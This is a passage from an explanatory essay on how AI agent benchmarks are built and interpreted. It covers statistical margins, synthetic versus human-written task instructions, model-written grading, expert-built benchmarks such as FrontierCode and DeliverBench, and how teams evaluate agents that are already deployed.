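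Running the same tasks again is cheaper but doesn't always help. If the agent has an even chance on every task, five runs of each reduce the margin of error from 9.8 to 4.4 points. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, the margin stays at 9.8. Real benchmarks fall between these two cases. FrontierCode's 150 tasks come from only 36 projects, and an agent that handles one project's conventions badly may fail all of that project's tasks. ExpertCrowd-SWE reduces this problem by spreading 100 tasks over 87 projects.

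Comparing two agents on the same tasks can be more precise than their separate margins suggest, because only the tasks on which they differ matter. If one agent passes *b* tasks that the other fails, and fails *c* tasks that the other passes, the standard error of the gap on *N* tasks is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N.

If agent A passes 67 of 100 tasks and agent B passes 64, the margin of error on the 3-point gap depends on how many tasks they disagree on. It is about 6 points if they disagree on nine (six in A's favour and three in B's) and about 11 if they disagree on 31 (17 in A's favour and 14 in B's). Both margins are larger than the gap, so a buyer has little reason to prefer A.

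Pigott ran each task five times and found no statistically significant difference between Claude Opus 5.5 (67.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (63.7%). Claude Fable 5.1 scored much lower, at 46.5%. The top scores are also close on APEX-Agents, a set of long tasks in banking, law and consulting that Mercor builds with experts. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% ± 4.7 and Opus 5.5 at 73.5% ± 4.9.

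A generated benchmark can easily have thousands of tasks and a margin of error of one or two points. That makes it better for detecting small differences, provided its tasks are sound and varied. But adding more tasks doesn't correct bias, just as adding more simulated customers doesn't.

### Human-written but unrealistic

SWE-bench Verified's instructions are problem reports that people wrote during real work, but they may poorly represent the requests a coding agent receives. A developer who reports a bug to strangers describes the background, the steps that cause it and the expected result. The same developer might paste an error message into a coding assistant's chat and ask for a fix.

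In *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025), Garg, Steenhoek and Huang tried to correct this by rewriting formal, human-written problem reports as the kind of query a developer would type. They based these synthetic versions on common patterns in developers' requests to a popular chat-based coding agent, and left the project, the fix and the tests unchanged. They conclude that the original public benchmarks overestimate some models' abilities by more than 50%, and a private benchmark by about 10% to 16%.

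Realism is only one possible reason for the change. A formal report on a public website may prompt a model to recall the fix, and rewriting the report removes that cue. The smaller effect on the private benchmark fits this explanation, although the two kinds of benchmark differ in other ways. A short query can also omit a detail that the hidden tests require, which makes the task unfair as well as more realistic. A developer could supply the missing detail if asked, but an agent that gets a single message has to guess. The experiment shows that scores depend heavily on how people phrase a request, but it doesn't establish that all of the lost points were undeserved.

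Even instructions that people write for a benchmark can be unlike ordinary requests. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* shows one from SWE-Bench Pro that is 6,008 characters long, mentions about 39 names from the code, and has headings for the problem and its justification. Such detail can be necessary, because if the tests call a function by a particular name, a fair instruction has to give that name. The tests can therefore make a request unrealistic no matter who writes it.

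Two benchmarks avoid this problem by giving models a larger role in grading. The instructions in Snorkel AI's benchmark read like ordinary messages, and a validation agent writes tests to suit each submitted solution, following recipes designed by experts. FrontierCode's task descriptions are a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and for complex tasks a language model adapts the prepared tests to the names and wording the agent chose. In both cases, synthetic tests allow more natural human requests. They also bring back the risks of model-written grading, since a model that adapts a test too generously could let a solution pass when it should fail.

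Both these expert benchmarks are therefore partly synthetic. Experts may also use models without anyone knowing. For example, a consultant paid to write a realistic assignment can ask a chatbot for a first draft.

### What real work loses on the way into a benchmark

Tasks collected from real work are not limited to what an author would think to invent, but designers still have to turn them into something an agent can attempt and a checker can grade. For *JoyFrontBench* (2026), researchers interviewed more than 30 engineers and data analysts at the Chinese retailer JD.com about web pages they needed. GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote these needs to remove confidential details and any dependence on databases, internal services and the company's infrastructure. The tested model makes up the data to fill the page.

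Human reviewers checked the 100 resulting specifications for ambiguity and for criteria that no one could observe. The specifications reflect real needs, but the benchmark leaves out connecting a page to an old internal system, which may be the hardest part of the actual job. A team at JD.com could use the benchmark to learn which agent builds better pages, but not how often a page would work once connected.

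*DeliverBench* (2026) keeps more of the original setting. Lawyers, investment bankers and other professionals supply projects that took weeks or months, along with the source records, drafts, feedback and acceptance standards. They then help divide each project into stages and decide what information the agent receives and when. The designers label materials as original, reconstructed or assumed, and exclude projects with gaps in the evidence that no one can fill. Such gaps may be more common in badly run projects, where professionals would also most like help.

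The need for grading further limits which tasks can be included. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) accepts long professional jobs, such as moving a running cheetah from one video into another, and rejects single edits, such as applying a colour filter. When there is no exact answer to match, it requires that the judgement "reduce to a measurable artifact". A finished video meets this condition, but calming an angry client doesn't. Generated tasks have the same limit because their checkers also need something to inspect.

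Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that, across 29 benchmarks, only 208 of 923 US occupations have a task with at least five test items. The benchmarks cover 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor sells expert-built evaluations and has an interest in showing gaps, and some of the uncovered occupations involve physical work that no software agent could do. Still, a high average on expert benchmarks is mostly evidence about the kinds of office work that designers could turn into test tasks.

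Meta has automated much of the work of turning code changes into tasks. Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Factory*, had a model search the company's accepted code changes for possible tasks, test them, and revise its own search terms and prompts when a set of tasks failed certain checks. People review the work at set points. One kind of check uses models whose relative strength is already known. The method rejected five deliberately broken graders, and when Shahidi and colleagues shuffled the models' labels, a candidate benchmark passed by luck in at most 1.4% of simulations.

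This approach could renew a benchmark much faster than maintainers who spend a week on each task. But if the system keeps revising a benchmark until stronger models beat weaker ones, the final ranking is partly a result of how the benchmark was built. If a supposedly weaker model really is better at Meta's own code, the method might treat that result as a fault and revise the benchmark to remove it. Shahidi and colleagues describe their checks as necessary for a valid benchmark but not sufficient.

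### Scores and results in use

In 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in production or pilot use for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026). Fifteen (75%) had no benchmark (a set of tasks with expected results) and relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of the agent. The researchers found some of the teams through their own contacts, and they advise against reading such figures as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

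The other five built their own benchmarks. One started from scratch with answers from experts, and four worked by "synthesizing existing data", namely test cases, logs and support tickets. "Synthesizing" here means combining material the teams already had, so these four benchmarks are closer to collected tasks than to tasks invented by a language model. Pan and colleagues mention synthetic data generation separately, as a future opportunity.

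The interviews also show why expert sets are rare in practice. Two teams, one working on insurance approvals for medical treatment, needed months to collect and label their data. Another team changes its voice agent's tools and dialogue for every client, so a single benchmark could not cover all its clients. Teams that had benchmarks tended to start with a small set of trusted questions and answers, then add real interactions that experts had reviewed.

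Deployed agents also work under different conditions from agents in the expert benchmarks. In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents took at most about ten steps before a person intervened. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the median run takes between 33 and 166 steps, depending on the model, without human intervention. The difference is large, though the two studies may count steps differently. An agent that often goes wrong at step 50 could still be useful to a team that checks its work at step 10, but its benchmark score would not reflect that usefulness.

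To show that a benchmark predicts results in use, researchers would need both benchmark scores and outcomes with real users for the same set of agents. Evidence that benchmarks agree with each other is easier to find. *One Capability or Many?* analysed results for more than 400 models and found that scores on four benchmarks of economically useful work, including GDPval, depend most strongly on the same underlying factor, which is separate from academic knowledge and from hard reasoning in physics. Models that do well on one of the four therefore tend to do well on the others. This could be because all four measure something employers need, or because developers train their models for this style of test.

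Agents' Last Exam expresses the hope that success on its tasks "may begin to register as real economic transformation". FrontierCode comes closer to measuring a concrete outcome, namely whether a maintainer accepts a change. Cognition could test its criteria by submitting agents' changes to maintainers who haven't seen the scores, but its announcement reports no such trial. In other fields, outcomes are slow to appear. The insurance team that Pan and colleagues interviewed learns of some of its agent's mistakes only when money is lost or a patient's approval is late.
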